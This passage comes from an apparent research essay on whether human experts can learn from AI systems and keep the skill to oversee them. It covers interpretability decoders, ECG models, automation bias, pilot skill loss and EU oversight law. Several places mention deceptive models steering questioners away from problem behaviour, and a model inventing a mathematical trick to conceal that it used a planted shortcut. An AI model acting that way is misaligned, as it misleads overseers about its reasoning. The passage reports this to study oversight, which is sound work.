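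This example is hypothetical, like the others in the paper, which reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues admit that an experiment would be hard to run. The learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one, which makes it difficult to repeat a result or isolate its cause. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for students during development. That would be quick and cheap, but a method that teaches a model well may not teach a person. A conversation also leaves nothing for other experts to examine, so they propose that the model should write a report at the end, which those experts could then dispute.

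Models also may not know why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach their grammar. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines two kinds of experiment that seemed to show that models can report on their own activations. In the first, a model predicted labels that researchers had derived from its activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the model could have succeeded without access to its internal state.

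In the second, researchers added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether anyone had tampered with them. Singh and colleagues included a third condition in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four models often reported tampering in this condition too. They seemed to detect something unusual without being able to tell what had caused it.

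This is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. If a cardiologist asks a model which signs in an ECG suggest valve disease, the answer is about hearts, so she can check it against textbooks and scans even if the model can't describe its own workings. If she asks why it gave a particular patient a low score, its answer may be plausible but have little connection to how it arrived at the score.

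The authors concede that their approach is poorly suited to deceptive models, because a conversation may never reach the behaviour that matters most, and a deceptive model can steer people away from it. They think inspecting the model's internals directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two methods in what they call "open-model surgery", in which researchers would alter parts of the model while questioning it and check whether its explanations matched the changes they saw. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it does not control.

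A model that is honest but wrong could do similar harm. If it has learned a false pattern, teaching it with a skilled tutor's methods will make the pattern easier to remember. The result is mis-skilling, as with the medical students in Teng and colleagues' experiment. An expert therefore needs a way to check what a model teaches, however helpful the model is.

### New words for machine concepts

Conversation also depends on shared vocabulary, and people may have no word for a concept that only a model uses. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* points out that people coin words, such as "doomscroll", when a full explanation would be tedious to repeat. People could also use a new word for a machine's concept in ordinary questions, such as when the concept applies or what its opposite would be.

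*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to create such words. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add an embedding for a made-up word and train only that embedding on examples of a concept, such as flattering answers. Anyone can then use the word in a prompt to get more of that behaviour, or ask the model what the word means. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the model's definition began "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

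To test a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt and see whether it produces the behaviour the word was trained to produce. This plug-in evaluation shows whether a definition works on a model, not whether it makes sense to a person. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts an example from this work. Researchers had trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, and the model gave "lack" as a synonym. The request "Give me a lack answer" made the model's answers much shorter, although no English speaker would understand it that way. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

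Researchers chose concepts such as flattery and answer length in advance, so people already understood them. The results show that a new word can capture a concept in a form the model responds to, but not that a person can learn an unfamiliar concept from the word. The grandmasters would probably have gained little from a name for an AlphaZero concept without examples of it.

### Translating activations into words

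A decoder is a second model that takes the first one's activations as input and produces text, so people don't have to rely on the first model's own answers. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), at the research lab Transluce, built one with two parts in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. The first part, an encoder, reduces the activations to a short list of concepts. The second part uses the list to answer a question about the model, such as whether it is using a shortcut.

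They tested it on a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the layer they studied, the model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list a of 4,096 activations. The encoder computes

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b).

Multiplying by W₁ gives a score for each of 32,768 concepts. Each concept is a direction among the activations, as in the AlphaZero study. Adding b shifts each score by a fixed amount. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and W₂ turns those 16 scores back into 4,096 numbers that the decoder can take as input.

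The researchers split passages of web text into three consecutive pieces and ran the model on the first two. The encoder received the activations from the middle piece, and the decoder had to predict the third. Training the two together taught the encoder to pass on the concepts that most helped the prediction, so nobody had to write the concepts by hand. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumed about its user. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its list of concepts to a particular answer. A person can also trace any answer back to the few concepts behind it.

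In one test, the researchers asked the model for a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder often revealed the hint, but it did best without the 16-concept limit, and lifting that limit means losing the short list that people could inspect. The list can also be hard to interpret. When the model assumed that a user was male, for example, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

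*Activation oracles* answer questions directly from a model's activations, without an intermediate list of concepts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training them on about a million examples, which took the equivalent of only 10 hours on one high-end chip for the smallest model. They are convenient but unreliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details and vague answers among their faults, along with a subtler problem called text inversion. Activations carry a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it. Such an answer, which any reader of the text could give, reveals nothing about what the model did with the text.

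### How to tell whether a translation is true

Nobody has a correct translation of an activation to compare a decoder's output with, so researchers need indirect tests. One is to translate the text back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models at Anthropic to do this. The first turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of English. The second sees only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. The researchers train both to make the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² small, which is the squared distance between the original and the estimate. They report success as

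1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the text was no more useful than guessing the average every time. Their tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the test checks whether the text identifies an activation, and a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly. Similarly, a postcode can lead a driver to the right street without describing the houses there.

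An experiment in the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* strongly supports this objection. Training normally begins with another model's guesses about what matters in each piece of text. The experimenters trained one tool on the usual guesses and another on guesses they had asked the model to make false. After full training on a small model, the two tools scored almost the same on recovering the activation, 0.70 and 0.68, yet 99.3% of the second tool's statements were implausible given the text. Both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to recover most of the activation.

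The first tool was also unreliable. Only 7.6% of its statements were plausible by the end of the recovery training, down from 21% before it began. Anthropic's tool for a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did better. According to the same post, 64% of its statements about the theme of the text were plausible, but only 24% of those about details were. For example, it correctly recognised a passage about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the output for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

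A stronger test is to change the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit", and the tool's text already mentioned a rabbit before that line began. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the new line rhymed on "mouse" or "house". Inserting the word "mouse" might simply have prompted the model to repeat it, so they also ran a test without that flaw. They asked for an odd number while the model's instructions offered a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, it gave odd numbers much more often.

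People can also confirm a translation with independent evidence, without having to trust the tool. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's output mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They searched the data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

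Later work tries to make individual statements easier to check. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This standard deliberately leaves out whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. People can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from. But this method mainly shows what the activation preserves of the input. A doctor who disagrees with a model already has the patient's ECG and needs to know how the model interpreted it.

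### Can an expert learn a field from a decoder?

None of these papers tests whether an expert can learn a field from a decoder. Huang and colleagues had another language model judge the answers in their case studies, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to audit models for hidden motives and faults. These uses are valuable, but they teach people about the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post by one of the creators of Predictive Concept Decoders, suggests putting a person in the decoder's place, so that training would favour concepts that help a human answer questions. That would come much closer to teaching, though it would take a lot of the person's time.

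A decoder like this would also be hard to build for EchoNext. The existing ones work on language models, and most start as copies of the model they study, so they can already produce sentences. EchoNext doesn't produce language, so its decoder would have to learn to connect activations with words, probably from cardiologists' descriptions of ECGs. It might then describe everything in terms cardiologists already use and miss the patterns they don't know.

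Suppose that someone built one anyway, and it reported that high scores often go with a slight notch in a certain wave. Researchers could test whether the notch predicts disease by measuring it in thousands of ECGs and comparing the results with scans. If it did, cardiologists could learn it, even if the decoder was wrong about what EchoNext responds to. An unreliable decoder can therefore be a useful source of research ideas, as long as somebody tests them. A cardiologist who wants to know why EchoNext gave her patient a low score can't test an explanation of that one score this way. She has to judge it by how well it fits her own reading of the ECG.

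## Why knowledge does not replace practice

Suppose researchers confirm that a notch in one wave of the ECG predicts valve disease, and every cardiologist in a hospital learns this in a lecture. The next morning they go back to a job in which EchoNext scores each ECG before they see it, and they read few recordings closely. If they were losing skill because they had stopped doing the task, they will keep losing it after the lecture. They will probably also forget the notch for lack of practice. This is a serious problem for premise 3, which requires experts to keep extracted knowledge as well as learn it.

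### What a lecture leaves out

The lecturer can describe the notch, explain why a diseased valve might cause it and warn about harmless conditions that resemble it. A cardiologist could repeat all of this and still miss the notch on the ECG of a patient who moved during the recording. To spot it there, she needs to have tried many times before, with a scan after each attempt to show whether she was right. Each result adjusts her judgement a little, such as how deep a notch has to be to justify a scan, and eventually she can't list all the adjustments. She also has to remember to look for the notch on a busy day, when nobody has told her that the ECG contains one.

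The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people can't fully put tacit knowledge into words. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe how heavily laboratory work depends on it. An experienced researcher can see that a curve has the wrong shape, or that a result looks too clean, without being able to say exactly why. Researchers also rarely publish their failed experiments. Bisht and colleagues argue that a language model trained on scientific papers therefore lacks both this tacit knowledge and the knowledge gained from failures. If they are right, nobody can get this knowledge from such a model, and scientists who hand over their laboratory work will have no other source for it.

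A model trained on records of the work itself has less of this problem. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain compounds. The model chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. EchoNext also learned from recordings and scans, not textbooks, so it may hold knowledge that no cardiologist has written down. But even if researchers find that knowledge and describe it well, a cardiologist who reads the description still has to learn to apply it.

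### Mathematics students with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a field experiment, with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, on what happens when learners can see answers without having to work them out. During practice sessions, one group could use a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT. A second group had a tutor based on the same model, GPT-4, that gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

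| Scores compared with the control group | During practice | On the later exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot had plenty of worked solutions, but they used the chatbot as a "crutch" and got less practice at finding solutions themselves. The guided tutor prevented the harm. Its students scored more than twice as high during practice as the control group, which used textbooks and notes, but no better on the exam, so their practice scores mostly measured how much help they were getting. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who had used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

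The two tools differed in more than their use of hints. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot had to work them out and could get them wrong. Some of the difference on the exam may therefore come from accuracy. The need for correct solutions also limits where the tutor's design can be used. Teachers can supply them for school mathematics, but a pattern that only EchoNext has detected can be checked only with a scan.

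A more recent experiment found that ordinary chatbots can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They let a random half use any AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote clearer and more relevant essays without AI.

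These students had spent 12% less time writing in the first session and 10% more time reading and searching for information. They had presumably written many essays before and lacked only knowledge of carbon capture, which a chatbot could supply. The Turkish students lacked the skill to solve the problems. This difference is roughly what one would expect if explanation can supply missing facts but not missing practice. How people used the chatbot also seems to have mattered. Students who mostly asked for explanations kept their gains on the test, but those who had it draft their essays wrote better ones only while they had AI. The students chose how to use it, though, so the groups may have differed from the start.

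### Employees who kept what they learned

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company as the company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced improved by about 30%.

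The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, agents' chats took about 15 to 25% less time than before the assistant arrived, whereas agents who had merely come to depend on it should have become slower. The improvement was larger than when the assistant was working, which suggests that the chats during outages were not typical. Better evidence of learning is that agents who lost the assistant after a month were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster.

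Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start kept these gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that an agent who tries a suggestion, such as stopping to summarise the customer's problem, learns from how the customer reacts, while one who ignores it misses that feedback. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) suggests that such feedback may explain why the agents learned and the Turkish students didn't, but he presents this as a hypothesis because neither study randomly varied how much feedback people got.

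The assistant also passed on tacit knowledge. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* explains that it had learned from records of successful chats, so its suggestions reflected what the best agents did, including habits that nobody had put in a manual. Less skilled agents began to write more like their best colleagues. This is encouraging for efforts to extract tacit knowledge, but the agents received that knowledge as suggestions they could try while doing the job. Before the assistant, their training consisted of short weekly sessions in which a manager might only tell them to work faster.

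The study provides less evidence about oversight. The researchers had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so the outage results measure only speed, and a fast agent can still accept a wrong suggestion. The most skilled agents, who would be the natural choice to catch such errors, did slightly worse on some measures of quality with the assistant, yet they followed its suggestions more and more often.

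### What airline pilots forget

Aviation has studied this problem longer than almost any other field. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising when something was wrong.

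Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the aids off.

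The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, a skill all of them had learned in training and none still practised. Only one completed the arrival and approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, most of them by two nautical miles or more. Four knew the altitude they should descend to, because they had read it on the chart and said it aloud, but they didn't descend. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

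The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments and disabled the automatic warnings. When an altimeter gave a wrong reading, all 16 said something was odd, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 followed them until the aircraft warned of a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Half of the pilots set off four or more of these warnings before getting the problem under control. An overseer who senses that an output is odd but can't work out what to do about it is in a similar position.

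The seven pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their refresher training did no better than the other nine, perhaps because such training tends to cover the same few failures. The groups were too small to show that practice doesn't work. The study also had no record of how well the pilots could navigate years earlier, so some may never have been good at it. However, those whose thoughts wandered most during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated.

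Manual control skills may decline more than these results suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, and their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as being more than 10 knots off the assigned speed, so they could have missed a smaller loss of precision.

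The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aviation in the United States, found that pilots typically fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually takeoff and landing. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, sometimes for the whole departure or arrival. It also asks airlines to include unexpected problems in simulator training, because pilots can do well in a familiar exercise without being able to handle a new one. The document is only guidance, but it lists exercises that federal rules require, including recovery from a stall and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings.

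### Keeping experts in practice

A hospital could adopt a similar policy for its cardiologists. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect ways for organisations and software developers to keep overseers competent. Their proposals are about AI agents, but most apply just as well to a diagnostic tool. They argue for these measures but don't test them.

One proposal is for experts to regularly work without AI, or to rotate between assisted and unassisted work. But any mistakes they make can harm someone. Going by the EchoNext comparison, a cardiologist who reads 100 real ECGs alone for practice would get about five more wrong than she would with the model's output. Time without the tool may also not be enough. The Polish colonoscopy doctors found fewer adenomas even though they regularly worked days without their tool, and nobody told them what they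 had missed on those days.

The cardiologist could instead record her own reading before the software shows her the score. The patient still benefits from the model, and the cardiologist practices on every ECG. The score can't influence her first opinion, and the hospital can later compare her reading with scan results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which trying mathematics problems before seeing a language model's answers helped students learn. The method depends on honest effort, though, and a doctor with forty ECGs to read could click "normal" each time and wait for the score. The cardiologist still needs scan results as feedback, because she would learn the model's mistakes if she relied on the score alone.

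Deliberate friction in the interface works in a similar way. The software might require the user to confirm an important step before it continues, or ask what evidence would change her mind. Mitchell and colleagues admit that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They also describe how users who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. Friction is therefore most likely to work if the software reserves it for a few serious decisions.

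Organisations can also plant known errors in a system's output and see whether the overseer catches them. This comes closer than the other proposals to measuring second-guessing itself. A missed error could mean that the overseer needs rest or more training. With real patients, the hospital would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it. Managers could also use the results to monitor staff, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that they might turn them into performance scores. Doctors would then have a reason to question every score the system gives, just in case, and would reject more correct ones.

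Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better explanations would solve the problem on their own. They reply that people need critical judgement to use an explanation, and that relying on AI weakens that judgement. The same applies to knowledge that researchers extract from a model. The more skill cardiologists have lost, the less they will learn from a lecture about the notch.

### Better cases to practise on

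Cardiologists can avoid most of these risks to patients by practising on old cases. A hospital's archive contains thousands of ECGs from patients who later had a scan. A cardiologist can read an ECG, commit to an answer and see the scan result a second later. Like a flight simulator, this gives her many attempts and quick, reliable feedback.

She doesn't need extraction to do this, but it could help her choose what to practise on. Suppose the notch appears in one ECG in 500. A doctor who reads 2,000 ECGs a year would see it about four times, too rarely to learn to recognise it well. Researchers who know what to search for could find 50 examples in the archive and mix them with harmless lookalikes. They could also collect cases in which the notch was present and EchoNext gave a low score, but a scan later found disease. These would teach her where the model fails as well as what it can detect.

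The AlphaZero study is better evidence for using extracted concepts to choose practice problems than for teaching them in lectures. The grandmasters' lesson was a short course of practice with feedback, and researchers used the concepts only to select the puzzles. Professional Go players also improved by working repeatedly with a program that evaluated their moves. Neither case shows that experts learn more from selected examples than from the same number of random ones. The only comparison of the two used neural networks as students, and the selected positions worked better.

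Selected cases can also mislead. If half the ECGs in a practice set show disease, a doctor may start to see disease too often in the clinic, where it is much less common. She will also know she is being tested and look harder than usual. The FAA's advice about unexpected problems applies here too. A hospital would need to include long runs of ordinary ECGs in the practice set and add some old cases, unannounced, to a normal day's work.

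### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that covers AI in many medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. The people in charge must be able to:

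- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its outputs correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The Act was originally due to apply these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

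A separate article requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article explains how those people should stay competent or requires anyone to test them without the system. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A hospital could appoint a qualified cardiologist, let her override EchoNext and appear to meet the requirements, even if she has hardly read an ECG closely in five years.

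### Who would pay

Practice takes up expensive staff time. If 20 cardiologists each spent two hours a week on archive cases, their hospital would lose 40 hours a week, about what one full-time doctor works. The time that AI saves could cover this, but the hospital will be under pressure to use it to treat more patients. The benefit of practice is also hard to see, because it consists mostly of catching rare errors. And when a well-practised doctor changes jobs, another hospital gets the benefit of her training.

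Employers have some reasons of their own to protect skills. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) draws six lessons from companies that are trying to gain from AI without making their workers less skilled. One is to use AI to minimise drudgery, since many workers would rather solve problems than do routine tasks. That will make the job more pleasant, but routine work is sometimes also practice. Cardiologists, for example, learn what a normal ECG looks like by reading hundreds of them, even though the work is dull.

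AI developers also have a reason to help preserve human expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the support assistant learned from the best agents' conversations. If those agents increasingly copy its suggestions, later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from and may be worse at handling new problems. They ask whether companies should pay workers for their data. Such payments would give experts a reason to keep working out their own answers, but only where the developer still needs human examples. EchoNext learned from scans that showed whether disease was present, so its developers have less reason to care whether cardiologists can still read an ECG.

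Federal rules make every airline pay for certain exercises, so no airline can gain an advantage by skipping them. A similar rule could require hospitals to test cardiologists regularly on reading ECGs without AI. Someone would have to decide how much practice is enough, which is unclear even in aviation. The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence to support the number.

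## When a weaker expert can correct a stronger system

Suppose the hospital pays for the practice, and its cardiologists stay as good at reading ECGs as they were. They are still less accurate than EchoNext. According to premise 4, experts who have learned from a system catch more of its errors. Even an expert who is less accurate than the system overall can improve its work, as long as she is right often enough in the cases where she changes its answer.

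### When overriding helps

Let a be the probability that the system is right. If it is wrong, the reviewer catches and fixes the error with probability d. If it is right, she wrongly overrides it with probability f. The final answer is right when she leaves a correct output alone or fixes a wrong one, so the final accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d.

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)d is greater than af, or

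d/f > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. It is just over three for EchoNext, which is 77% accurate, and rises steeply as accuracy increases.

A reviewer who fixes half of the errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one correct output in 20 (f = 0.05) has a d/f ratio of 10. The last two columns of the table show the results if she only flags outputs and each flag leads to a second review that is always correct.

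| Accuracy of the system alone | Ratio d/f needed | Accuracy after her overrides | Accuracy with second looks | Second looks per error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 86% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 95% | 19 | 92.75% | 97.5% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 94.55% | 99.5% | 10.9 |

Her overrides help a system that is right less than about 91% of the time and harm a better one. With the 99% system, she could wrongly override at most one in 198 correct outputs without making the results worse. She is as skilled as she was with the 80% system, but the 99% system gives her more correct outputs to spoil. A better system's remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, which would lower d.

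Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose that leaving an error in place does k times as much harm as overriding a correct output. The reviewer then helps if

d/f > a/(k(1 − a)).

If fixing an error does ten times as much good as spoiling a correct output does harm (k = 10), the expert can help with a lower ratio of the share of errors she fixes to the share of correct outputs she spoils. The ratio she needs falls from 19 to 1.9 for the 95% system, and from 99 to 9.9 for the 99% system. In 1,000 cases with the 99% system, she fixes five of the ten errors and spoils about 50 correct outputs, so she does only slightly more good than harm.

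The value of k depends on whether the cardiologist overrides a low or a high EchoNext score. If she wrongly overrides a low score, a healthy patient gets an unneeded scan, but if she wrongly overrides a high one, a patient with heart failure may go home untreated. A hospital could therefore let her order a scan on her own judgement but require a colleague's agreement to cancel one.

A scan is also a second look. If it is always right, her false alarms do no damage to accuracy and cost only time and money. But a fallible second look can bring the original problem back. If it gives the right answer with probability s, whatever the system's answer was, she needs

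d/f > a(1 − s)/((1 − a)s).

When s is 0.9, this divides the required ratio by nine. A reviewer of the 99% system then needs a ratio of 11, so one with a ratio of 10 still does slight harm.

### Why people accept wrong answers

d and f depend on how people react to the system's answer. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion too readily, lowers d. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. With EchoNext, the typical error of omission would be sending a patient home because of a low score.

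*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people may overlook signs of an error, or assume that the machine's judgement is better than their own. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

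Experts are also vulnerable to wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the two accuracy figures.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Ratio d/f |
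|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.6 |

Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, a reviewer needed a ratio above 2.3 to improve on them. Only the very experienced radiologists managed this, and with the same ratio they would have made the results worse if more than about 72% of the suggestions had been right. Some of the wrong overrides may have been small disagreements, because the rating scale has several neighbouring categories. The experiment was also a simulation, in which no patient depended on the answer.

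The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without the bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Some of the bias in the literature may therefore come from participants who had no reason to check the AI's output carefully.

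A less comforting result comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored an average of 14 percentage points lower than the others across the six cases. If the sound advice helped both groups equally, the gap on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. The course's general warnings about AI evidently did not protect them. Warnings about particular cases may work better. In a similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors scored 7.6 points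 higher when they saw a general accuracy figure for ChatGPT and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on three other models.

More medical training seems to protect against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation of breast imaging in which residents with more training had about one eleventh the odds of automation bias of residents with less. But only 20 residents took part, and they read written descriptions, not images.

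People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice is called algorithm aversion, and it raises f.

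### How teams compare with the machine alone

Advice from an AI system can make a person more accurate even when the person can't improve the system's accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting radiographs, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice would make people more accurate overall if it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%. A mediocre system can easily be right that often, but to improve a good system, a person has to be highly selective about which of its answers to change.

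Large reviews show the same contrast. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined the results of 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only small samples by hand. But their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a similar shortfall of 0.23.

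The most important case for oversight is when the AI is the stronger party. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the earlier review, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better, as the formula would predict. However, results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages don't show that a weaker reviewer always does harm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23.

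More recent medical evidence is consistent with the averages. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

These experiments may underestimate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies with usable data behind the 2024 review. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. A cardiologist who works with EchoNext for years and sees scan results has a much better chance to learn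 when to doubt it, at least for patients who get a scan.

The *AutoAnalysis* results also suggest dividing work between people and AI, since combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task. This link may not be causal, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. But it fits the arithmetic, since a reviewer does less harm if she leaves alone the outputs she is unlikely to improve.

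### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many systems display reasons with their outputs, in the hope that people will notice bad ones. Haag's (2026) study of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on classification tasks. Adding explanations to an AI's answers improved people's performance by only 0.09 standard deviations. The gain was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which could be chance, and 0.28 in the least rigorous studies.

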